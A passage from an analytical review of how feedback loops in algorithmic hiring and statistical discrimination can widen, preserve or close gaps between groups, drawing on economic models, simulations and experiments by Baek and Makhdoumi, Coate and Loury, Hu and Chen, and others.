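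Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a system whose first training data contained no successful member of a group that made up 15% of the population. The system rejected everyone in the group in every round, however often it retrained. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random good case above a random bad one, which is 0.5 for a coin toss. On the firm's own records, the faulty system scored 0.811 and a system with representative data scored 0.795, so anyone comparing the two on those records would have chosen the faulty one. On the whole population, the faulty system scored 0.660 and the other scored 0.756.

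Chien and colleagues also produced the lockout by changing the approval threshold in the first period only. For an employer, the equivalent would be one unusually selective year, such as one with a partial hiring freeze. The researchers add that permanent rejection isn't always a mistake, since the rejected people might have failed. But the firm can't tell from its own data whether they would have.

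A feature can also come to look decisive because everyone the firm hires has it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that translates easily to hiring. Every applicant would succeed in the job, and one in ten has a certain credential. The model learns only the weight on the credential, which can't be negative. If it were trained on everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero. But once the weight is even slightly positive, the firm accepts only people with the credential. All of them succeed, and retraining pushes the weight to its maximum, as far as possible from the right answer, even though the applicants haven't changed. Most real models also learn a baseline success rate, which could account for some of that success, so the example proves that the error has no general limit but doesn't estimate its usual size. Still,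 it closely resembles Xiao's worry about degrees.

Some field evidence suggests that rejected applicants include people who would have passed an interview. In Cowgill's experiment, a firm interviewed candidates its screeners would have turned down, and more than a third passed. Without the experiment, the firm would have had no interview results for these candidates.

### Five kinds of loop

Missing outcomes are only one way a decision can affect later data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted the feedback loops in them by what the decision changes. The paper uses hiring as one example of the model loop. The other examples in the table are adapted from its cases in lending, college admissions and recommendation systems.

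| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in hiring | Bias it can affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who applies next | People from a group that the firm keeps rejecting stop applying | Unrepresentative data |
| Individual | What people can do | A new hire gains skills that a rejected applicant doesn't | Real differences with an unfair history |
| Feature | What the firm can observe | The job appears on the new hire's résumé | Mismeasured features |
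| Model | Whose outcomes enter the training data | The firm learns only how its hires perform | Unrepresentative data |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | Managers give a low-scoring hire less training, and the hire's work suffers | Mismeasured labels |

The outcome loop makes it especially hard for an employer to validate its model. If managers know the scores and act on them, low scorers will do worse, and the ratings will seem to prove the model right. Hiding the scores from managers would stop this loop but not the model loop.

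A firm has no model loop if it never retrains its model, or if it sees outcomes for every applicant, whether or not it hires them. A loop also need not be harmful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommendation system that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation gave the system accurate new information about the user, and the underestimate eventually vanished, partly because the system could keep learning about people it had misjudged.

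### Two identical groups with different futures

*The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, by Baek and Makhdoumi, gives the clearest theory of how a small difference between groups can grow in hiring. Statistical discrimination is the economists' term for unequal treatment by employers who have no prejudice and only use the information they have. In this model, that information depends on whom the firm has hired recently.

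Each applicant has a skill *S*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The distribution is the same in every group. The firm can't observe *S*. It gets a noisy signal,

*O* = *S* + *ε*

where the noise *ε* is also normal, with mean 0 and variance *σ*². A large *σ*² means that the firm is bad at judging people from this group. The firm knows how noisy its signals are, so it discounts them, and its best estimate of the applicant's skill is

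E[*S* | *O*] = *O* / (1 + *σ*²)

The firm hires everyone whose estimate is above a threshold *τ*. Suppose *τ* is 1 and an applicant's signal is 2. If *σ*² is 0.5, the estimate is 1.33 and the firm hires the applicant. If *σ*² is 1.9, the estimate is 0.69 and the firm rejects the applicant. The noise hurts the group, even though it is as likely to raise an applicant's signal as to lower it, because the firm gives a strong signal less weight.

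The share of the group that the firm hires in round *t* is therefore

*q<sub>t</sub>* = 1 − Φ(*τ*√(1 + *σ<sub>t</sub>*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise in the next round depends on how many people the firm has just hired:

*σ*²<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 1 / (*P* × *q<sub>t</sub>*)<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *P* is the size of the group, so *P* × *q<sub>t</sub>* is the amount of hiring, and *b* sets how quickly more hiring reduces the noise. The units are arbitrary, and one unit of hiring brings the noise variance to 1, which is also the variance of skill. Baek and Makhdoumi give two reasons for the rule. New employees provide performance data, and they also help to judge later applicants like themselves. For example, an alumnus of a college knows what counts as a good grade there. The rule counts only the latest round of hiring, on the grounds that staff leave and the skills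 a job needs change.

They proved that a group can end up in one of two stable states. If the threshold *τ* is too high for the group's size, hiring from the group always shrinks towards zero. If *τ* is low enough, hiring settles at a constant, positive rate when the group's noise starts below a critical level, and shrinks towards zero when it starts above that level.

Their example has *P* = 12, *τ* = 1 and *b* = 1. Take two groups with these values that differ only in the noise they start with, 1.9 for one and 2.1 for the other. In the first group, √2.9 is 1.703, and 4.43% of a normal distribution lies above that, so the firm hires 4.43% of applicants. The amount of hiring is 12 × 0.0443 = 0.531, and the next noise variance is 1 / 0.531 = 1.88, slightly lower than before. In the second group the firm hires 3.91%, and the noise rises from 2.10 to 2.13. Repeating the calculation gives these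 results:

| Updates | First group: noise | First group: hired | Second group: noise | Second group: hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.90 | 4.4% | 2.10 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1.78 | 4.8% | 2.39 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 5.4% | 7.2 | 0.2% |
| 11 | 1.55 | 5.5% | 39 | Practically none |
| 20 | 1.30 | 6.5% | No limit | None |

The critical noise level is about 1.99, and the first group is moving toward a noise variance of 1.24 and a hiring rate of 6.7%. After five updates, the difference between the groups still looks minor, and an auditor might attribute it to chance. The second group then collapses within a few more rounds. Both groups are hired at lower rates than their skills justify, since a firm that could see skill perfectly would hire 15.9% of each.

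### Small groups

A small group provides less experience at any given hiring rate, so the firm judges it less well. Baek and Makhdoumi proved that a smaller group needs a better start than a larger one to avoid the bad outcome, and that its hiring rate is lower even when it succeeds. Their example shows how strong this can be if only the size changes:

| Group size | Noise must start below | Long-run hiring rate |
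| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | No level is low enough | 0% |
| 12 | 1.99 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 3.09 | 9.7% |
| 24 | 4.58 | 12.4% |

The cut-off is at a size of about 11.7, very close to the size used in the example, so it would be a mistake to treat the sudden collapse as typical. But the ranking by size holds generally in the model. A firm that applied the same rules to groups that were equal except in size would hire a smaller share of the smaller group, and after some years its records would seem to justify this.

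Competition between groups makes the problem worse. So far, the firm has hired everyone above a fixed threshold, so one group's success doesn't reduce the other's chances. In another version, two groups compete for a fixed number of jobs. If there are few enough jobs, the smaller group eventually gets none, even if the firm began by hiring the same share of each group. With more jobs and a similar start, the firm keeps hiring from both groups, but at a lower rate from the smaller one.

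### Why a short, strong push can work better than a long, mild one

Because there are two stable states, a temporary measure has a lasting effect only if it brings the noise below the critical level before the measure ends.

Suppose that hiring from the second group has already fallen to nothing, and the firm decides to hire 3% of the group's applicants every year for 20 years. The noise in each of those years is 1 / (12 × 0.03) = 2.78, which is above 1.99, and hiring falls back to practically nothing four updates after the programme ends. If the firm instead hires 5% for a single year, the noise drops to 1.67 and hiring from the group rises to the good outcome without further intervention, even though this programme hires only one-twelfth as many people.

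Baek and Makhdoumi also proved that if one group is already in the good state and that state exists for the other group too, hiring the other group at the same rate for one round is always enough. Quotas for demographic groups are often illegal in the United States, so Baek and Makhdoumi suggest treating the matched rate as a benchmark that a firm could approach through wider recruitment. The firm could also reduce the noise directly, for example with more interviews.

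They speculate that affirmative action may never have brought US colleges to the point where the improvement could sustain itself. Colleges had used it for decades when the Supreme Court banned it in admissions in 2023, and early data showed Black enrolment falling at three-quarters of colleges. This explanation is a simplification, as they acknowledge, and the fall is weak evidence for it, because enrolment would fall after a ban under almost any theory in which the policy had an effect.

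### How much depends on the assumptions

The main result holds under several changes to the model. For example, the noise can depend partly on older rounds without changing the critical level. Two other changes matter more.

A firm that hires no one from a group may still know something about it from experience with other groups, and that knowledge limits the noise. If the limit is below the critical level, every starting point leads to the good outcome. A weaker limit leaves two possible outcomes but makes the bad one less severe. In the example, if the noise can't go above 2.5, the unlucky group ends with a hiring rate of 3.1% instead of zero, still less than half of the lucky group's 6.7%.

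The other is how selective the firm is. The model requires *τ* to be above zero, so that an average applicant doesn't get the job. If the bar is below average, noise raises a group's selection rate. With *τ* at −0.2, a firm with perfect information would accept 58% of a group, and a firm with a noise variance of 2 would accept 64%, because it pulls its estimates towards the average, which is above the bar. The pymetrics models recommended 58% of applicants for the average position. If they worked like this, knowing less about a group would have raised its selection rate at that stage, and this particular loop would not have started. The loop is more plausible at the final choice, when a firm picks a few people from many.

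Baek and Makhdoumi then dropped the formula for noise and simulated a firm that uses an ordinary learned model. In each of 100 rounds, 5,000 people apply, each with ten features. The firm scores them by linear regression, hires those above a threshold, observes the true skill of those it hired, discards its old data and refits the regression. With perfect knowledge, it would have hired 30% of applicants. Over 300 runs for each starting condition, it always ended up hiring either nobody or between 20.0% and 25.1% of applicants. The more data it started with, the less likely it was to end up hiring nobody.

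Most of the credit for the zeros goes to a statistical technique called regularisation, which shrinks a model's weights towards zero when data are scarce. With one feature *x*, the estimated weight is

Σ *x<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* / (*λ* + Σ *x<sub>i</sub>*²)

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the skill of hire *i* and *λ* is a constant that the engineer chooses. If the firm has few hires, *λ* dominates the denominator and the weight is close to zero. Every applicant then gets a score near zero, nobody clears the bar, and there is no new data. Baek and Makhdoumi say openly that this is a key driver of the result. Shrinkage is common practice, but an engineer who saw a model reject all 5,000 applicants would surely intervene. The danger is greater when it happens to one small group inside a system that otherwise works.

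### If firms never throw data away

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, instead assume that each firm can use the records of everyone hired before. Firms hire in sequence, one worker each. The paper models this market as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which a player doesn't know which machine pays best and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each firm simply hires the candidate with the highest estimated skill.

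There are two groups with identical skills, but firms don't know this and estimate the link between features and skill separately for each. The measure of failure is regret, the total skill that firms lose by not picking the best candidate:

Reg(*N*) = Σ (skill of the best candidate − skill of the candidate hired)

where the sum runs over *N* hires, and skill means the part that a candidate's features could predict.

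If each firm chooses between one candidate from each group, the market corrects itself. Early bad luck may make firms underrate a group, but sometimes the other group's candidate is weak. A firm then hires from the underrated group, and everyone learns from the result. Regret, the total loss from poor hiring choices, grows roughly with √*N*, where *N* is the number of hires, so with 100 times as many hires the loss per hire is about a tenth as large.

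This correction can fail when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose ten majority candidates compete with one minority candidate, and firms underrate the minority. The minority candidate has a chance only when all ten of the others look poor. If each has an even chance of being below average, that happens once in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 rounds. Komiyama and Noda proved that if the number of majority candidates exceeds log<sub>2</sub> *N*, where *N* is the number of hires, there is a substantial chance that no firm ever hires from the minority after the initial sample. For 1,000 hires, that threshold is about ten. Regret then grows in proportion to *N*, so firms never get better at hiring. Ten to one is a larger imbalance than their word "small" suggests, but in their simulations the minority was also shut out with ten majority candidates to two minority candidates, and this became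 more common as the majority grew.

Their first remedy is a subsidy for hiring people about whom firms know little. Its size is the difference between the firm's best estimate of a candidate and the highest estimate that the data can reasonably support. It shrinks as data accumulate but never quite ends, so they also propose a version that stops once firms know enough to continue learning by themselves. This makes regret grow no faster than the permanent subsidy does, and the total cost hardly rises with the number of hires. (The subsidy pays for exploration, which a firm could also build into its own algorithm.)

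The second remedy is the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In the model, each firm interviews two finalists and learns something about them that their applications didn't show. A minority finalist can then overcome a low initial estimate if interviews are informative enough. But a permanent rule can exclude stronger candidates. In a pool of ten majority and two minority candidates, the second-best majority candidate will often be better than the best minority candidate because the majority group is larger, and the rule keeps that person from becoming a finalist. In a simulation, dropping the rule after 100 rounds led to less regret and fairer hiring than keeping it.

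Temporary help can be enough in both models, but the kind that works differs. Baek and Makhdoumi note that hiring one person in each of 100 rounds is as useful as hiring 100 people at once if data last for ever, but much less useful if data go stale. So a firm choosing between a slow programme and a sudden one should first ask how long a record stays useful, which depends on the job and probably on staff turnover.

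Both models also assume that the firm judges each group separately. If the groups are identical, a single model for everyone would learn about both from every hire, and neither lockout would arise in this form. Pooling the groups is less safe when a feature means different things in each, as the university degree did in the earlier example, because the weight the model gives that feature then mostly reflects its meaning in the larger group.

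### When the model's own choices become the labels

So far the label has been some measure of performance, but many hiring models instead predict the decision to hire. The firm then has a label for every applicant. If recruiters follow the model's advice, however, the new labels are the model's own output.

In the worked example, the employer's model, trained on "was hired", scored A at 27.5% and B at 12.7%, so the next 402 jobs all went to A. If the firm adds those results to its records and retrains, A's score rises to 677 out of 2,000, or 33.9%, and B's falls to 127 out of 2,000, or 6.4%. A year later the scores are 36.0% and 4.2%, although the applicants have not changed. If the firm had instead filled the jobs each year in the old proportions, 275 from A and 127 from B, the scores would have stayed at 27.5% and 12.7% after every retraining.

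*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) makes the same contrast with photographs of health workers. Suppose that two-thirds are nurses, one-third are doctors, and the pictures don't show which is which. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse, so the next training set contains a higher share of nurses. A model that labels a random two-thirds as nurses keeps the share unchanged.

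Their theorem puts a limit on the drift. In each round the data grow by *m* examples that people labelled and *k* that the model labelled. If a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than *δ*, and this error doesn't increase as the data grow, then after any number of rounds

change in bias ≤ ((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × *δ*

If *δ* is 2 percentage points, the bias can move by at most 4 points when the model supplies half of the new labels, and by at most 10 points when it supplies four-fifths. An employer could therefore slow the drift by having recruiters decide some cases without the model's advice.

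Taori and Hashimoto tested this on images and text, not on hiring. When they trained an image classifier on data in which half of the pictures were dogs, its bias towards dogs grew by only 0.8 points when it supplied four-fifths of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Bias was much worse in a model that labelled people in scenes of everyday activities. For activities where about 70% of the people were female, the first model labelled 90% of them female. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied four-fifths of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. For activities with mostly men, the labels became more male. With such a large *δ*, the limit exceeds 100% and gives no protection.

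Even a perfectly stable system would preserve the recruiters' bias, because the theorem measures change from the original human labels. The theorem also assumes that the people who supply fresh labels don't change. The data would become fairer if recruiters did, and less fair if they started to judge candidates as the model does.

### What makes a gap grow, persist or close

The table brings these conditions together. All of them come from proofs, simulations or the worked example.

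| Effect on the gap | Condition | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows | The label is the hiring decision, and the firm always takes the top scorers | Worked example; Taori and Hashimoto on images |
| Grows | The firm relies on recent hires, is selective, and starts out too poor at judging one group | Baek and Makhdoumi |
| Grows | Groups of unequal size compete for very few jobs | Baek and Makhdoumi |
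| Persists | The model underrates a group so badly that the firm never hires from it | Chien and colleagues; Komiyama and Noda |
| Persists | The label is the hiring decision, and the model repeats the old proportions | Worked example; Taori and Hashimoto |
| Closes for a while, then returns | The firm hires a few more people from the group but stays above the critical noise level | Baek and Makhdoumi |
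| Closes | Equal numbers apply from two equally able groups, and firms keep all their data | Komiyama and Noda |
| Closes, if the groups are the same size | One strong round of hiring, or background knowledge, brings the noise below the critical level | Baek and Makhdoumi |

An employer could find out which rows apply to it, because it knows which label it uses, how long it keeps data, how selective it is and how many people it has hired from each group. But nobody has estimated the critical noise level for a real firm.

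### Evidence from real employers

A limited search found no study that followed a deployed hiring model through repeated retraining. The feedback part of the Inevitability claim therefore rests on theory and simulation, with field evidence for only some of its components.

The closest study is *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), which uses one firm's past records. Its models are first trained on applicants the firm interviewed. They then select from the applicants of 2018 and 2019, and the outcomes of those they select are added to the training data. The retraining and the applicants were real, but the exercise was run afterwards and had no effect on the firm's decisions. Outcomes were also available only for applicants the firm's recruiters had chosen to interview. When a model selected someone the recruiters had passed over, it therefore had no result to learn from, whereas it would have had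 one if it had actually chosen whom to interview.

The pymetrics system was in use and learned from clients' current employees, so its past recommendations could have affected its later training data. A client that rebuilt its model after a few years could have trained the new one on people who had passed the first model's screening. To test for this loop, researchers would need to know when each client rebuilt its model and which employees it used each time. They could then run every version of a client's model on the same set of applicants, as Bommasani and colleagues did with models for different positions. This would show whether the gap between groups had widened for reasons other than changes in who applied. To show that the loop was the cause, researchers would also need a comparison with models retrained on people hired some other way.

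## Can the loop run through applicants and the wider labour market?

Hiring decisions can change workers' skills as well as the firm's records. If workers from one group expect employers to turn them down, they have less reason to train. Those who don't train will be less skilled, and a model that predicts this will be right. In most of the loops examined so far, applicants stayed the same and the firm misjudged them, so better data could have exposed the mistake. Here, better data may simply confirm the firm's judgment. Economists worked out this logic decades before employers used learned models, but the evidence for it still comes mostly from theory, simulation and laboratory experiments.

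### Expectations that confirm themselves

Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who set it out in 1973. A year earlier, Edmund Phelps had explained unequal treatment by assuming that groups already differed, either in average productivity or in how accurately employers could judge them. Arrow showed that groups with no initial differences could end up unequal. For this to happen, employers must be able to see a worker's group at no cost, must pay something to find out how productive the worker is, and must start with some belief about each group.

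In Arrow's version, employers paid the groups different wages for the same work, which is now illegal and fairly easy to detect. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, assumed equal pay and looked at who gets the better jobs. In their model, workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. The employer can't see who trained and has only a test, whose result is sometimes unclear.

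Suppose the better job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from nothing to $10,000 in both groups, A and B. Trained workers pass the test 40% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The employer loses three times as much on an untrained worker in the job as it gains on a trained one, so it accepts a worker with an unclear result only if the chance that the worker trained is at least 75%.

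| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that employers expect to have trained | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result trained | 92% | 67% |
| Do employers accept unclear results? | Yes | No |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to the worker | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share who train | 80% | 40% |
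| Share who get the job | 84% | 16% |

In group B, employers expect 40 workers in every 100 to have trained. If so, 24 trained and 12 untrained workers get unclear results. Only two-thirds of these 36 trained, so employers turn them all down. Training then raises a worker's chance of the job from zero to 40%, which makes it worth $4,000. Since 40% of workers can train for less than that, the employers' expectation is correct. Their expectation of 80% for group A is correct for the same reason.

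The groups differ only in what employers expected of them. If employers had expected more than half of B to train, they would have accepted unclear results, and 80% of B would have trained. A learned model would not reveal this, even with perfect records of who had trained. It would accurately estimate the chance that a worker with an unclear result had trained as 92% in A and 67% in B.

An employer who understood this still couldn't fix it alone, because workers don't know in advance which employer they will meet. Suppose one employer in ten starts accepting unclear results from B. Training becomes worth $4,400, 44% of B workers train, and 70% of B's unclear results come from trained workers. The lenient employers still lose money, because they need 75% to break even. They reach that only when a quarter of all employers accept unclear results from B.

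### How equal selection rates can backfire

A government could require employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. Coate and Loury proved that this requirement sometimes removes the stereotype permanently and sometimes makes it worse.

Suppose B is a tenth of the workforce in the example. The cheapest way for employers to comply is to leave A alone and lower the standard for B until 84% of B get the job too. If 40% of B have trained, employers must accept everyone in B with an unclear result and two-thirds of those who fail. A B worker who doesn't train now has a 73% chance of the job, so training is worth only $2,667, and the share of B who train drops to 27%. Employers then have to accept even more people who fail. The share who train eventually settles at 20%, half what it was before the rule, although both groups get the job at the same rate. Coate and Loury call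 this a patronising equilibrium. If the government withdrew the rule, employers would go back to rejecting B workers with unclear results.

An outcome where 80% of each group trains also satisfies the rule, but in this example any small doubt about B leads away from it. Coate and Loury found that the good outcome is certain under other conditions, such as when the test reveals little about who trained. Fang and Moro conclude from the wider theoretical literature that unequal outcomes typically remain possible under such policies.

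Laboratory experiments have produced more encouraging results. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome but not the patronising one, because participants trained more than the theory predicted. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) induced discrimination in a simple labour market, then subsidised firms for hiring the disadvantaged workers. Subsidies of different sizes and lengths all practically eliminated the discrimination. The experimenters set the costs and rewards in these markets, so the results show how people respond to such incentives but not whether real workers face them.

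### A temporary rule at the point of entry

Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, apply the equal-rate rule only in the temporary labour market to which workers first apply. Firms there must hire the same share of each group. Workers who get in later move to a permanent market, where firms hire on each worker's record of good and bad results and no rule applies. Workers rejected from the temporary market can never compete for a skilled job.

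The loop runs through a group's reputation, which is the share of all its members who have recently produced good results at work. A better reputation gives the group's next generation better access to resources, which makes training cheaper for them. Hu and Chen assume that ability has the same distribution in both groups.

If firms ignore group membership, they set one level of training for everybody. Training costs more in the group with the worse reputation, so its members need more ability to reach that level. Fewer of them get in, and the group's reputation can stay low indefinitely. Under the equal-rate rule, firms set a separate bar for each group, and the people who clear the two bars are equally able. The entrants still differ in how well training has prepared them, but this difference shrinks on the way to results:

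gap in good results = *ε* × gap in qualifications

*ε* = *F<sub>U</sub>*(*p<sub>H</sub>* − *p<sub>U</sub>*) − *F<sub>Q</sub>*(*p<sub>H</sub>* − *p<sub>Q</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>H</sub>* is the chance that someone who works hard produces a good result, and *p<sub>Q</sub>* and *p<sub>U</sub>* are the chances for qualified and unqualified people who don't work hard. *F<sub>Q</sub>* and *F<sub>U</sub>* are the shares of qualified and unqualified people who don't work hard. Suppose the three chances are 90%, 50% and 20%, and that 40% of the qualified and 70% of the unqualified don't work hard. Then *ε* is 0.33, and a 30-point gap in qualifications becomes a 10-point gap in results. If the next generation's gap in qualifications is then at most 10 points, its gap in results is at most about 3 points. Eventually firms would hire equal shares of each group without the rule, so the rule can end.

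The step from results back to qualifications is the weakest part of the proof. Hu and Chen state that this step never enlarges the gap, but they don't specify how strongly the cost of training depends on reputation. If the dependence were strong enough, the gap could reopen.

Hu and Chen also show that the rule can leave nobody worse off when firms want more skilled workers than they can get. The members of the favoured group who lose a temporary job because of the rule would not have got a permanent one anyway.

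The rule doesn't backfire as it can in Coate and Loury's model because firms can see how much each applicant has trained. Applicants must still train to meet a lower bar, whereas employers who rely on an imperfect test can meet a quota by promoting people who never trained. The case for a temporary rule therefore depends partly on how well employers can observe training, and partly on whose beliefs sustain the gap. The economists Ashley Craig and Roland Fryer analysed a market in which the beliefs of either workers or firms can sustain a gap, and found that policies aimed at one side worked much less well.

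### Luck, and what makes it last

In Hu and Chen's model, the groups start with different reputations, and in Coate and Loury's, employers expect different things of each group. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a gap could arise between groups that start out identical and are always treated fairly.

In each generation, a programme has places for a fraction *α* of the population. The running example is a selective college, but the model also covers competitive jobs. People are either high or low types. The programme takes high types first and fills any remaining places with low types, taking each type at the same rate from every group. Someone who gets a place is a high type in the next generation with probability *p*. In the basic version, a high type who doesn't get a place stays high with a lower probability, *q*, and a low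 type who doesn't get a place stays low.

Gaps arise by chance, especially in small groups. When there were places for 10% of the population and about ten people in each group, nearly all the high types could at some point come from one group. With 100 people in each group, the widest gap over 100 generations still averaged about half of the possible maximum. Few countries have groups that small, but firms often choose whom to promote from groups of this size.

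The gaps then fade, because the trailing group has more low types and so gets more of the leftover places. Suppose there are places for 30% of the population, *p* is 0.9, and 37% of one group and 17% of the other are high types. In the equations, this 20-point gap shrinks on average by about 14% per generation, so it takes about five generations to halve, or more than a century at 25 years per generation. If *p* is 0.99, the gap takes about 48 generations to halve, because a more effective programme leaves fewer places for newcomers.

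Pokharel and colleagues then changed one assumption. People who miss out on a place get a small extra chance, *ε*, of being a high type if their group currently has more high types than the other. With *ε* at 0.03, *q* at zero and the other values as before, the equations settle with about 35% of the leading group and 20% of the trailing group as high types. The leading group holds 62% of the places, permanently. If *ε* reaches

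2*α*(1 − *p*) / (1 − 2*α*)

which is 0.15 in this case, the trailing group ends up with no places at all. Only chance decided which group would lead. A more realistic simulation, with 500 people per group and a continuous scale of ability, gave similar results. Without the bonus each group took about half of the places, and with a small one the leading group took about 60%.

Both versions have scarce places, selection by merit and advantages that pass from one generation to the next. These features slow the closing of a gap but don't make it permanent. The gap is permanent only if people also get a bonus from their group's lead, so anyone who argues that merit-based hiring must entrench inequality needs to show that such a bonus exists.

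Personal contacts are a plausible source. Pokharel and colleagues cite Pedulla and Pager's finding that Black Americans have smaller networks to help them find work, and apply and get hired at lower rates. This fits Xiao's emphasis on social capital, though it doesn't measure *ε*. Pokharel and colleagues also suggest that algorithmic monoculture could have the same effect as the bonus if similar algorithms come to favour the same groups. This is an analogy, because their model doesn't include hiring algorithms.

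### Scores that decide who gets help

Austria's public employment service built a system that predicts job seekers' chances of finding work and sorts them into groups with high, moderate and low prospects. The service considers it most cost-effective to help the moderate group. The system's use of gender as a predictor contributed to a public controversy. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) simulates a simpler system inspired by this one, using invented data.

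Each simulated job seeker has two skills, and one group has less of the second skill on average. Employers see both skills, but the service sees only the first. The service uses past cases to estimate whether each person will find work soon, and updates its predictions as new cases come in. People with high predicted prospects get brief help and return to the market at once. Those with low predicted prospects get longer help, which improves their skills more but keeps them out of the market for five rounds.

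When the service used group membership in its predictions, the skill gap among job seekers narrowed under all four tested ways of distributing help but never closed. It narrowed least when only people with high predicted prospects got help. When the service ignored group membership, the gap hardly changed, with one exception.

Using group membership also misclassified some people. Of those classed as low-prospect, 10–20% had high prospects and were in that class only because of their group. This share roughly doubled when employers were also biased.

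A low score usually led to extra training in this simulation, but in hiring it leads to rejection, so the narrowing gap doesn't support using group membership in a hiring tool. The simulation also omits the moderate class that the Austrian service favours. New job seekers always come from an unchanging population, so the model can show a gap narrowing among the unemployed but not a loop that changes society. Scher and colleagues describe the model as a proof of concept, not an analysis of the Austrian system.

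### From national inequality to image searches to hiring choices

A loop could also run through what people see online. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for the word "person" in the local language of 37 countries and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with more gender inequality. Three months later, they found the same pattern in 52 countries, where inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that share. These are correlations, so something else about the countries could explain both the inequality and the search results.

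Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, audited four search engines and also found that image results were biased against women. This supports the claim that the bias exists, but not that it is linked to national inequality.

Vlasceanu and Amodio then tested whether such results affect hiring choices. They showed 130 US participants images of workers in four unfamiliar occupations, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). For some occupations 90% of the workers shown were men, as in the "person" results for Hungary or Turkey, and for others half were men, as in Iceland or Finland. Participants chose between a man and a woman for a job in each occupation. They chose the woman about 24 percentage points more often after seeing the balanced images. In two further experiments, images of mostly women moved people's expectations or choices towards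 women.

The participants weren't recruiters, and the pictures were almost all they knew about the jobs. Someone who has just seen nine male wigmakers and one female one may reasonably infer that most wigmakers are men. A recruiter who knows the occupation would probably rely less on a page of images. The participants also made their choices right after a single viewing, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts.

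### Which links have evidence?

| Link | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Employers treat equally qualified groups differently | Observed in correspondence tests, including the one by Kline and colleagues |
| Workers train less when they expect less reward, which confirms employers' low expectations | Modelled by Coate and Loury; studied in laboratory markets |
| A group's poor results at work make training costlier for its next generation | Assumed by Hu and Chen, who cite field research in support |
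| People who miss out do better if their group is ahead | Modelled by Pokharel and colleagues; research on job networks is suggestive |
| Predicted prospects change job seekers' skills through the help they get | Simulated by Scher and colleagues |
| Countries with more gender inequality have more men in image results | Observed by Vlasceanu and Amodio, as a correlation |
| Image results influence hiring choices | Observed by Vlasceanu and Amodio in experiments with unfamiliar jobs |
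| Those hiring choices increase national inequality | Suggested by Vlasceanu and Amodio, but not tested |

### Rival employers and shared vendors

When employers overlook capable people, a rival can profit by hiring them. If enough rivals do, the workers find jobs and the loop weakens. This should work best when only one firm has made a mistake. More than a third of the extra candidates Cowgill's algorithm put forward passed their interviews, and a competitor could have hired them. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination was concentrated in a minority of large firms, which suggests applicants can often find a fairer employer.

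Competition does less to correct a self-confirming expectation. In the first example, 24 of every 100 workers in B trained but didn't get the job. A rival employer with the same test can't tell them apart from the 12 untrained workers who also got unclear results. If it hires all 36, it gains 24 units from the trained workers and loses 36 units on the others. It could profit with a better test. It could also profit by announcing its standard before workers train, if they could be sure of reaching that employer. Coate and Loury left competition out of their model but acknowledged that it might undermine discriminatory beliefs in the long run, and that letting workers choose their employers could matter.

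Movement between employers can even keep discrimination going. Club Troppo's *Self-perpetuating discrimination* (2015) reprints the abstract of a paper by Cavounidis and Lang. In their model, employers monitor Black workers and dismiss those who do badly, but keep white workers without monitoring them. The dismissed workers look for jobs again, which lowers the average productivity of Black job seekers and gives the next employer a reason to monitor them. For example, if 80 of every 100 new workers are productive, the other 20 lose their jobs and apply again alongside the next 100. Only 80 of those 120 applicants, or 67%, are productive, although the share among new workers is still 80%.

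Wages can also stay unequal when candidates are free to leave. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) models equally skilled candidates who negotiate with a firm over the value their work will create. Either side can leave to find another match. If everyone expects one type of candidate to settle for less, leaving doesn't help those candidates, because the next firm expects the same. Suppose half of the candidates are of each type, each round of delay costs 10% of the value, and leaving costs another 10%. Then one type can keep 80% of the value and the other 20%, and nobody gains by acting differently. The paper also shows that a learning algorithm can settle on unequal terms in a simpler version of the game.

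Shared vendors could weaken competition further. A rival can find overlooked workers only if it judges them differently, and employers that buy the same scores will tend to overlook the same people. In the training example, leniency towards B benefits an employer only if at least a quarter of employers adopt it. A vendor that set the standard for more than three-quarters of them could therefore keep B's training low even if every other employer were lenient. Nobody has measured such a threshold in a real market, and two pymetrics clients rarely used exactly the same model.

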